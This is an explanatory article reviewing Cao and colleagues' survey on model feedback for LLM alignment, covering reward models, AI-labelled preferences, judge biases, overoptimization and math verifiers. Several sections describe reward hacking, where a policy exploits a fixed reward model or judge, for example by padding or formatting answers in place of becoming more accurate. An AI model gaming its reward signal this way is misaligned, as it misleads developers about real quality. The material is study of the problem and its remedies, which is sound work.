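# Boxi Cao and colleagues' survey on model feedback: reward models, verifiers and AI critiques

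## What does the survey mean by model feedback, and how does a reward model supply it?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and behave as people want, which is what most language model researchers mean by alignment. This training has long depended on people, who write example answers for the model to copy or read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In model feedback, a second model evaluates the responses instead. It returns a number, a verdict or a written comment, which developers use to train the first model or to choose among its outputs.

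In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) survey automated alignment, their term for ways to align a model with as little human labor as possible. Model feedback is one of the survey's four categories. The thirteen researchers worked at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba. Boxi Cao announced the work in June 2024 as the first survey of its subject. They last revised it on September 3, 2024, before most reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers appeared.

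The survey starts from two problems with human labels. They are expensive, because good labels need careful annotators and enlarging the dataset costs more money. They also become less reliable as models improve, because a person who cannot tell which of two answers is better cannot supply a useful label. The second problem is more serious in the long run, since a larger budget does not solve it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily judge.

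Cao and colleagues sort the proposed substitutes by where the training signal comes from. Inductive bias methods use an assumption about how language models behave to get better outputs from the target model (the one being aligned) itself, for example by sampling many answers to a math problem and keeping the most frequent one. Behavior imitation trains the target model to copy the outputs of another model, which may be stronger or weaker. Model feedback uses another model to evaluate the target model's outputs. Environment feedback comes from sources other than a trained judge, such as a code interpreter's error messages or the views of the public. The survey lists some work under both imitation and model feedback, because a preference label written by a strong model is both a behavior to copy and a judgment on a response.

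Model feedback comes in three forms. A scalar signal is a single number, usually from a reward model trained to estimate human approval. A binary signal is a verifier's judgment that a response is right or wrong, and is used mostly in mathematics. A text signal is a critique that describes a response's faults and may suggest corrections. The scalar form is the oldest of the three in alignment work, and the survey gives it the most space.

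### How a preference becomes a number

The standard setting for a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. Developers fine-tune the language model on example prompts and good responses, so that it answers in roughly the right way.
2. They collect preference data, pairs of responses to one prompt with a label for the better one, and train a reward model on it.
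3. They let the language model, now called the policy, write responses to new prompts, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual algorithm in the survey's account is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

The reward model is normally a language model itself. As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the construction, developers replace its last layer, which would otherwise predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Nobody tells the model what that number should be. Annotators say only which response is better, and a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects their choices to scores:

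P(first response preferred) = σ(r_first − r_second), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the annotators' actual choices. For one pair:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first response. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the training step pushes the scores toward the opposite order, with a much larger adjustment than in the first case. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way.

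The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same probability and loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts. Some reinforcement learning algorithms account for this. Group relative policy optimization, which Wang and colleagues use, samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, which removes any constant offset.

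In the third step, developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Developers include it because the reward model was trained on a limited range of text, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's output moves further from that range.

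A reward model trained on a few thousand or a few hundred thousand human judgments can score any number of new responses, which is the efficiency that Cao and colleagues emphasize. This addresses the complaint about cost but does much less to improve reliability, since the labels still come from annotators who may be unable to tell good work from bad, and the reward model learns their mistakes too.

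### Better reward models and other uses of the score

The survey devotes much of its section on scalar rewards to the quality of the preference data, which it describes as sparse, inconsistent and lacking in detail.

To address the sparsity of preference data, Cao and colleagues point to preference pre-training, which Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021. Websites such as StackExchange and Reddit have many answers that users have already voted up or down. A model can learn from these rankings first, so that it needs fewer purpose-made labels afterward. Another approach, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human annotators with a language model.

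Annotators' labels are inconsistent because annotators apply different standards. A reward model trained on their pooled labels has to give one number to a response that half of them liked and half did not. The survey's remedies include averaging several reward models, training separately for objectives such as helpfulness and safety, and predicting the whole distribution of preferences instead of a single score. Only the last preserves the disagreement, and a developer who uses it for reinforcement learning must still decide how to turn the distribution into one number.

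Feedback is more detailed when scores apply to smaller parts of a response. A single score for a long response gives the policy no information about which passage earned it. Cao and colleagues describe work that scores spans of text or individual tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. They recommend this finer scoring for reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil an otherwise sound solution.

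The same score has uses outside reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This can be done without training, when the model is answering a prompt, but the survey treats it mainly as a way to produce examples for further fine-tuning. Related methods use the whole ranking of the n responses, or mark each training example with a token for its reward level, so that the model also learns to recognize and avoid poor responses.

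A reward model can also steer decoding, the process of generating text token by token. In reward-augmented decoding, one of the survey's examples, a reward model scores the most probable next tokens, and the system raises or lowers their probabilities based on the scores. The target model's weights don't change, so developers don't need to train it further. However, responses take longer to generate, and Cao and colleagues add that their quality still needs to improve.

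### WorldPM: preference pre-training at scale

Keming Lu and Bowen Yu, who co-wrote the survey, later worked with Wang and colleagues on a large test of preference pre-training. The team collected posts from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, paired answers to the same post, and counted the one with more net votes as better. With 800,000 pairs from each site, StackExchange gave the best reward model on every benchmark they used. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did almost as well on general human preferences, which suggests that votes on proofs and calculations can also help a model judge other kinds of answers. The team then trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked their loss on twelve test sets.

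The effect of more data depended on what the test measured. On adversarial tests, where the worse response is well written but contains a planted error or misses the question, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On objective tests, where only one response is correct, the effect also depended on model size. The smallest model did not generalize to any of the six test sets, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all six. On subjective tests, which record the preferences of people or GPT-4, more data did not help at any size, and loss rose on some tests.

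Wang and colleagues attribute part of this last result to style. Early in training, the reward model classified 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter. The second figure rose as training continued, which means the model was relying less on length. Many subjective test sets favor longer, more heavily formatted answers, so a model that has stopped relying on length and formatting can lose points there while getting better at judging content. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because correcting for style changed the results on the crowd-sourced and GPT-4 labels but made little difference on a set labeled by trained experts, where extra data had not helped either. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more training data still brought no improvement,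 which Wang and colleagues call an open question.

Pre-training on forum data helped ordinary reward-model training most when human labels were few. With about 7,000 human comparisons, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 60.8% to 69.3% on a test of code and from 64.8% to 66.7% on human preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. With 800,000 comparisons, these gains shrank to about one percentage point, and a few scores on other tests fell slightly. The results support the survey's case for pre-training as a remedy for scarce data, but they give little reason to expect that scale alone will settle matters of taste, on which annotators themselves disagree.

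### Does the reward model set the upper bound?

Cao and colleagues justify their focus on reward models with a strong claim, citing Zheng and colleagues (2023), that the reward model's performance "determines the potential upper bound of the model's alignment." This is nearly true by definition if a policy is trained without limit, because the policy ends up producing whatever scores highest. If the reward model ranks a bad response first, further training can't fix that. (Training hard against a flawed score can even lower true quality, which researchers call overoptimization.) Developers rarely train to that limit, though. They want to know which of several reward models will produce the best policy, and they usually judge by accuracy, the share of labeled pairs that a reward model ranks correctly.

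Six of Cao's colleagues on the survey, Xinyu Lu, Yaojie Lu, Hongyu Lin, Ben He, Xianpei Han and Le Sun, helped to test that measure soon afterwards. No formula gives true human preferences, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made their own ground truth. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the "golden" standard, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the outcome of optimizing against it. They measured that outcome as the improvement in golden score from using the proxy, divided by the improvement from using the golden model directly. If the proxy raised the golden score by 1.5 points and the golden model would have raised it by 2, the result was 0.75.

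More accurate proxies tended to produce better outcomes, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the proxies by accuracy also ranked them by outcome. Wen and colleagues still call the relationship weak, because proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. They expected the higher correlation for best-of-n because it is a milder form of optimization. By the standard formula, choosing the best of n responses moves the output distribution a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original policy, which is only about 1.8 for n = 16. They ran PPO with no penalty for moving away from the original policy, so it could reach outputs on which the proxy and golden model disagree.

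The experiment's design probably makes accuracy look like a better measure of a reward model than it is in practice. All ten reward models and the policy started from the same Llama 3 model, and the proxy reward models differed mainly in how many random label errors they were trained on. Reward models in practice come from different base models and training sets, and their errors tend to be systematic, such as scoring longer responses too highly.

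*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more diverse set of reward models than the synthetic experiment used. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and for most prompts the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. To check whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice, the researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt on seven standard tests of ability. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance, a higher correlation than in the synthetic experiment.

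The results were different when Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy with 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good. Some top-scoring reward models did badly. These came from a different model lineage than the policy, such as a reward model built on Meta's Llama Instruct and used to train a policy from the Allen Institute's Tulu series. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used in PPO also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not enough, and they advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

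Reinforcement learning needs more from a reward model than a correct ranking. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to all those the policy is likely to write, each update barely changes the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows without limit as the spread of these scores, called the reward variance, shrinks toward zero.

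They confirmed the effect by compressing the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing its rankings. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on the compressed scores improved more slowly than policies trained with reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own response pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training with one less accurate reward model beat training on the true reward. The advantage faded in longer runs because true quality under the inaccurate models leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. The survey's claim therefore fits the results of long training better than those of the short runs common in practice. Because the spread of scores depends on what the policy tends to write, the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly.

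Later experiments mostly suggest that accuracy is a worse guide than it had seemed. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 different reward models each, and found that rank correlations between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Their analysis suggests that this is because many ranking errors do no damage. An undeservedly high score hardly matters if the policy almost never writes that response, and too low a score for a mediocre response can even help by keeping the policy from settling on it. They devised a version of accuracy that ignores harmless errors. It usually predicted improvement better, though its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

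Two other comparisons show that a reward model's benchmark score does not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained with it. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy separately against two reward models that write out a rationale before their verdict. The reward models scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2 data. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the lower-scoring model kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and got the best chat performance from the largest. The smallest tended to push the policy toward longer answers, and a higher score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to a better policy.

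If accuracy is a poor forecast, a developer might instead look at how a particular reward model scores a particular policy's responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, for developers who have changed a reward model and want to know the effect before training. They sampled responses from the current policy, scored them with the old and new reward models, and checked whether the change favored responses that the learned reward already overrated compared with stronger judges. The resulting ranking of edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their measured effects over the first 30 training steps. By step 200 the order of the experimental edits had reversed, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept theirs. When the team repeated the calculation partway through training, some of the incentives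 created by the edits had grown and others had changed sign, because the policy was now writing different responses.

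## Can AI preferences replace human ones, and what happens when a model is trained hard against a learned score?

Cao and colleagues describe two ways to get preference pairs from a language model instead of human annotators. In the first, the model ranks several responses to a prompt, sometimes using principles or rules that people wrote. In the second, it writes both responses itself. Developers ask it for a good response and a bad one, or use two prompts that encourage opposite behavior, and the request determines which response is labeled better. The second way needs no judge, but a deliberately bad response may not resemble the mistakes the target model makes.

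According to the survey, RLAIF, which uses such AI-made preferences, "can achieve comparable or superior performance to RLHF," and the whole procedure can run "without human effort." The performance claim fairly summarizes the one paper cited for it, but "without human effort" goes too far.

### The evidence for RLAIF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI and human labels on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. The large version of PaLM 2 labeled pairs of responses, and the smallest version served as the policy and reward models. For each pair, the team used the probabilities that the labeler gave to the answers "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels, ran reinforcement learning against each, and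 had people evaluate the results.

| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators chose the policy trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, neither significantly different from an even split. The results were therefore "comparable" on these two tasks and "superior" only on the third. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

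The labeler was larger than the model being trained, so some of the gain could have come from the labeler's greater ability. To check this, the team repeated the summarization experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeler. Its labels agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time, against 78% for the large version. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large version did the labeling, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This fits the later finding that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of the policy trained with it.

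The 78% figure is slightly higher than the 73–77% agreement among human annotators on the same summarization dataset, but the comparison favors the model. Lee and colleagues measured the labeler only on pairs where the annotator had a strong preference, and those pairs are probably easier to judge.

### Where people still take part

Even in these experiments, people wrote the labeling instructions and most of the material that the models learned from. The human role is easier to see in an earlier system from the AI company Anthropic. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles. The team started with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. The model revised its answers using the principles, and the team fine-tuned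 it on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained with human harm labels. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. Earlier annotators had rewarded evasive answers, but Bai and colleagues told the new evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

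Principles greatly reduce the number of human judgments, but each remaining judgment has far more influence, because a badly worded principle can affect every pair that the labeler compares under it, while a mistaken label affects only one. Bai and colleagues said that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a larger group should redevelop them. In another chapter, Cao and colleagues write that principles from one research team cannot represent the values of different groups, and they point to a later project that collected principles from the public. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many systems still use some human supervision to keep AI labels anchored to human judgment.

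### How biased are AI judges?

The survey's main reservation about AI preferences is the quality of the labels. It gives the example of position bias, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The survey cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which measured three biases and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

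To test position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and had three models compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favored whichever answer came first. This was a hard test, since the two answers were often about equally good.

Position bias has since become small in some models but has not disappeared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far each one's rate of choosing the first response was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and was still 8.3 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Two of the most biased judges were also among the most consistent across repeated runs, so repeating a comparison in the same order would not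 reveal the bias. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), three judges picked the first response 61–66% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports a preference for the first response in all five languages tested.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, concluded instead that position bias was negligible in five recent models. But he measured it with pairs of identical responses, for which a tie is the obvious answer. Zheng and colleagues reported that judges in 2023 already passed that test but failed when the answers were merely similar.

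Verbosity bias is a preference for longer responses that are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Recent measurements of this bias conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik tested answers expanded to almost three times their length. Three of his five judges clearly favored the longer version, one was neutral and one slightly preferred the shorter. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) may help explain the conflict. In its tests, GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, but it penalized obvious filler. Its bias was toward text that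 looks substantial, which a word count can miss.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. On 30 pairs with the same content, two human annotators preferred the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

The third bias, self-enhancement, is a judge's preference for its own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the bias exists.

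Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used a better design. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. For each answer, the team took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. This cancels out the answer's quality, because a good answer should rank well with every judge. All eight models placed their own answers closer to first than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The reason is unclear. A model may favor its own style, but one that has learned a medical error would also tend to repeat it in its answer and rank that answer highly.

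These biases matter to different degrees in training. Developers can largely cancel position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did. A judge's general preference for its own style matters most when it compares responses from several models, and less when the policy wrote both. Reordering does not remove a preference for elaborate, well-formatted text, so that preference enters the labels and then the reward model. A policy can then satisfy it by adding headings to every answer, which is much easier than becoming more accurate.

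### Overoptimization

The survey gives overoptimization one short paragraph, in a passage on training reward models. It says that "through learning, the reward model performs poorly instead," and cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. This wording is misleading, because the researchers finished training each reward model and then left it unchanged. The responses it had to score did change, and as optimization favored those with higher and higher scores, the scores became a worse guide to quality.

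Gao and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues later, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment because the experiment needed a great many labels. The team had the 6-billion-parameter gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized responses against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

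The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The curves depend on how far optimization has moved the distribution of responses, measured by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy.

Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Rewards are measured relative to the starting policy, which scores zero. The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and its training data, and their values differ between the two methods.

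For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold reward is d − 0.25d². The slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero at d = 2, where the reward peaks at 1 and the KL divergence is 4. This divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, so the best choice is to draw about 147 responses. Drawing 6 would give about three-quarters of the maximum gain. Drawing 22,000 would give about the same, because selecting from that many responses favors the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

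For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the logarithm makes the decline after it more gradual. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. If a proxy score is true quality plus random noise, some responses score highest partly because their noise happened to be favorable, so selecting them improves quality less than the proxy predicts. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this gain never turns into a loss. They attribute the actual decline mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will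 eventually write answers long enough for this to be false.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. The usual penalty on KL divergence limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. In this setup, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The authors warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

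### How far can a given amount of data be pushed?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. The reasoning resembles picking the best of N random items. If their quality follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best one grows only as the square root of log N. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, so in this simplified model the dataset can only help to choose among those. Real reward models generalize to responses they have never seen, so it is unclear how well the formula would apply to them.

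The √log M formula fitted the experiments surprisingly well. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold labels. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on new prompts. For the smallest proxies, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the square root, although the results for the larger proxies did favor the square root.

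For developers, the main change is that the right amount of optimization depends on how much data they have. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so each doubling of the dataset raises the limit by the same fixed amount. The returns also diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy. Their stand-in for reinforcement learning gave more weight to high-scoring responses in a fixed sample, so it could not produce the new kinds of response that a trained policy might discover.

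### Reward hacking and its remedies

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the signal instead of doing what the designers intended. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization of a reward model as a special case. The survey uses the term "reward hacking" in a chapter on models that improve through self-play, where a generator writes responses and a second model judges them, but not in its later chapter on model feedback. Cao and colleagues warn that if the judge's instructions stay the same while the generator trains, the generator can learn to exploit the judge. The same is true of any fixed reward model, so the warning belongs in the chapter on model feedback too. The survey mentions four remedies across the two chapters.

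Pessimism means giving a response less credit when its score is uncertain. In a 2023 analysis that the survey cites, Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the ordinary best estimate of reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the preference data cover the relevant kinds of response. One way to apply pessimism is to train an ensemble of several reward models and give less credit to responses on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods reduced overoptimization, including some by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." Disagreement cannot expose an error that all the reward models share, such as giving too much credit for formatting because they were trained on the same biased labels.

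Iterative retraining means collecting new preferences on the current policy's responses and using them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold reward. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and did not test the prediction. Retraining would reduce the losses from unfamiliar responses but not those from random noise.

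Lee and colleagues avoided retraining by having a language model score each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that used labels from the same small labeler. One likely reason is that a general language model isn't tied to a narrow set of training pairs that the policy can drift away from. But it is still a fixed judge, so longer training could expose the weakness that the survey describes.

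In adversarial updating, the policy and the reward model take turns improving against each other. This keeps the reward model from staying fixed, but the updates need some reliable standard of quality. One related method treats reference answers as good and the policy's own answers as bad. Cao and colleagues point out that reference answers to open-ended questions may not be the best possible, and that the method leaves no room for the policy to surpass them.

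The survey also suggests judging by written principles, which developers can revise quickly, but only after they notice a policy exploiting the current ones. Principles also do not remove a judge's biases. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored their own answers when given five written criteria, and still did when part of the experiment was repeated without them. Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions raised agreement with people by about one percentage point on summaries and had almost no effect on judgments of helpfulness. Soumik got larger gains, 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, by combining written criteria, step-by-step reasoning and judging in both orders. None of these three comparisons tested whether the changes made the judge harder for a policy to exploit during training.

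## How do verifiers judge answers and reasoning steps?

Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so a verifier has a narrower task than a reward model that scores helpfulness. Cao and colleagues distinguish outcome verifiers, which judge whether the final answer is correct, from process verifiers, which judge each step of the solution because faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer.

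The survey covers two kinds of outcome verifier. If developers know the correct answer, a short program can compare it with the model's answer. If they don't, they can train a model to estimate whether an answer is correct, though this verifier can be wrong or fooled like any other reward model. Cao and colleagues present the trained verifier as a substitute for known answers, which are expensive to collect. Training it still requires known answers, but afterward it can judge problems without them.

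### Trained verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built an early outcome verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 grade-school problems, and the team marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks. It outputs a probability, so the survey's word "binary" describes the training labels better than the verifier's score.

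On new problems, choosing the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100 helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which is an early case of overoptimization.

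A verifier trained only on whether final answers are correct also learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To avoid this, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label each step of a solution up to the first error. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A process verifier trained on it estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. For example, four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.3 give about 0.24.

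This verifier selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, well ahead of an outcome verifier and majority voting. The process and outcome verifiers were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process verifier to label them. Step labels still gave better results than outcome labels. All of these experiments used verifiers only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

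### Labeling steps by sampling

Labeling reasoning steps takes skilled annotators many hours, so the survey calls for research on building process verifiers automatically. The main method available at the time was Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a quantity from repeated random trials. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) uses it in a three-step procedure.

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a model-written solution, and cut the solution off after the step to be labeled.
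2. Have a language model complete the solution eight times from that point.
3. Count the completions that reach the known answer. Their share is the soft label. The hard label is "correct" if at least one completion gets there.

Suppose the problem is to add 4 to 15% of 80, and the step gives 15% of 80 as 13. Five of the eight completions use this value and answer 17. The other three recalculate the percentage as 12 and reach the right answer, 16. The soft label is 3/8, and the hard label is "correct", although the step is wrong.

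These noisy labels were still useful. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0% when the reward came from a process verifier trained on hard labels, and to 31.3% when it came from an outcome verifier.

### Evidence from the survey's authors

Keming Lu and Bowen Yu, the two survey authors who worked on WorldPM, also helped build *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether verifiers can find wrong steps. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the earliest error, if any, in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. The work was hard even for them, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three annotators agreed.

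Among solutions with the correct final answer, the experts found faulty steps in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for one set of olympiad-level problems and 51.8% for the hardest set. Missing justifications counted as errors. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may have different rates. But because the share rises with difficulty, outcome labels are less informative about the reasoning on harder problems, where people most need help checking it.

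Yu also worked on *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which compared three sources of step labels. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each source and tested the resulting verifiers in two ways. The first test, ProcessBench, measures how often a verifier finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a sound one. The reported F1 score is here the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so a verifier that approved everything would score zero. In the second test, the verifier chose among eight solutions to each problem and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct.

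| Source of step labels | Training samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results for finding errors, with less than a third of the data, and the worst for choosing answers. The gaps in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. A plausible cause of the reversal is that marking down a correct answer for a faulty step helps a verifier find errors but can lower its score when only the answer counts. On ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer and a faulty step, a verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data detected the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

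### Future success and present correctness

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of sampled labels to what sampling measures. A process verifier should judge whether the current step is correct, but sampling estimates how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer later. That likelihood also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is and how good the model is at noticing mistakes.

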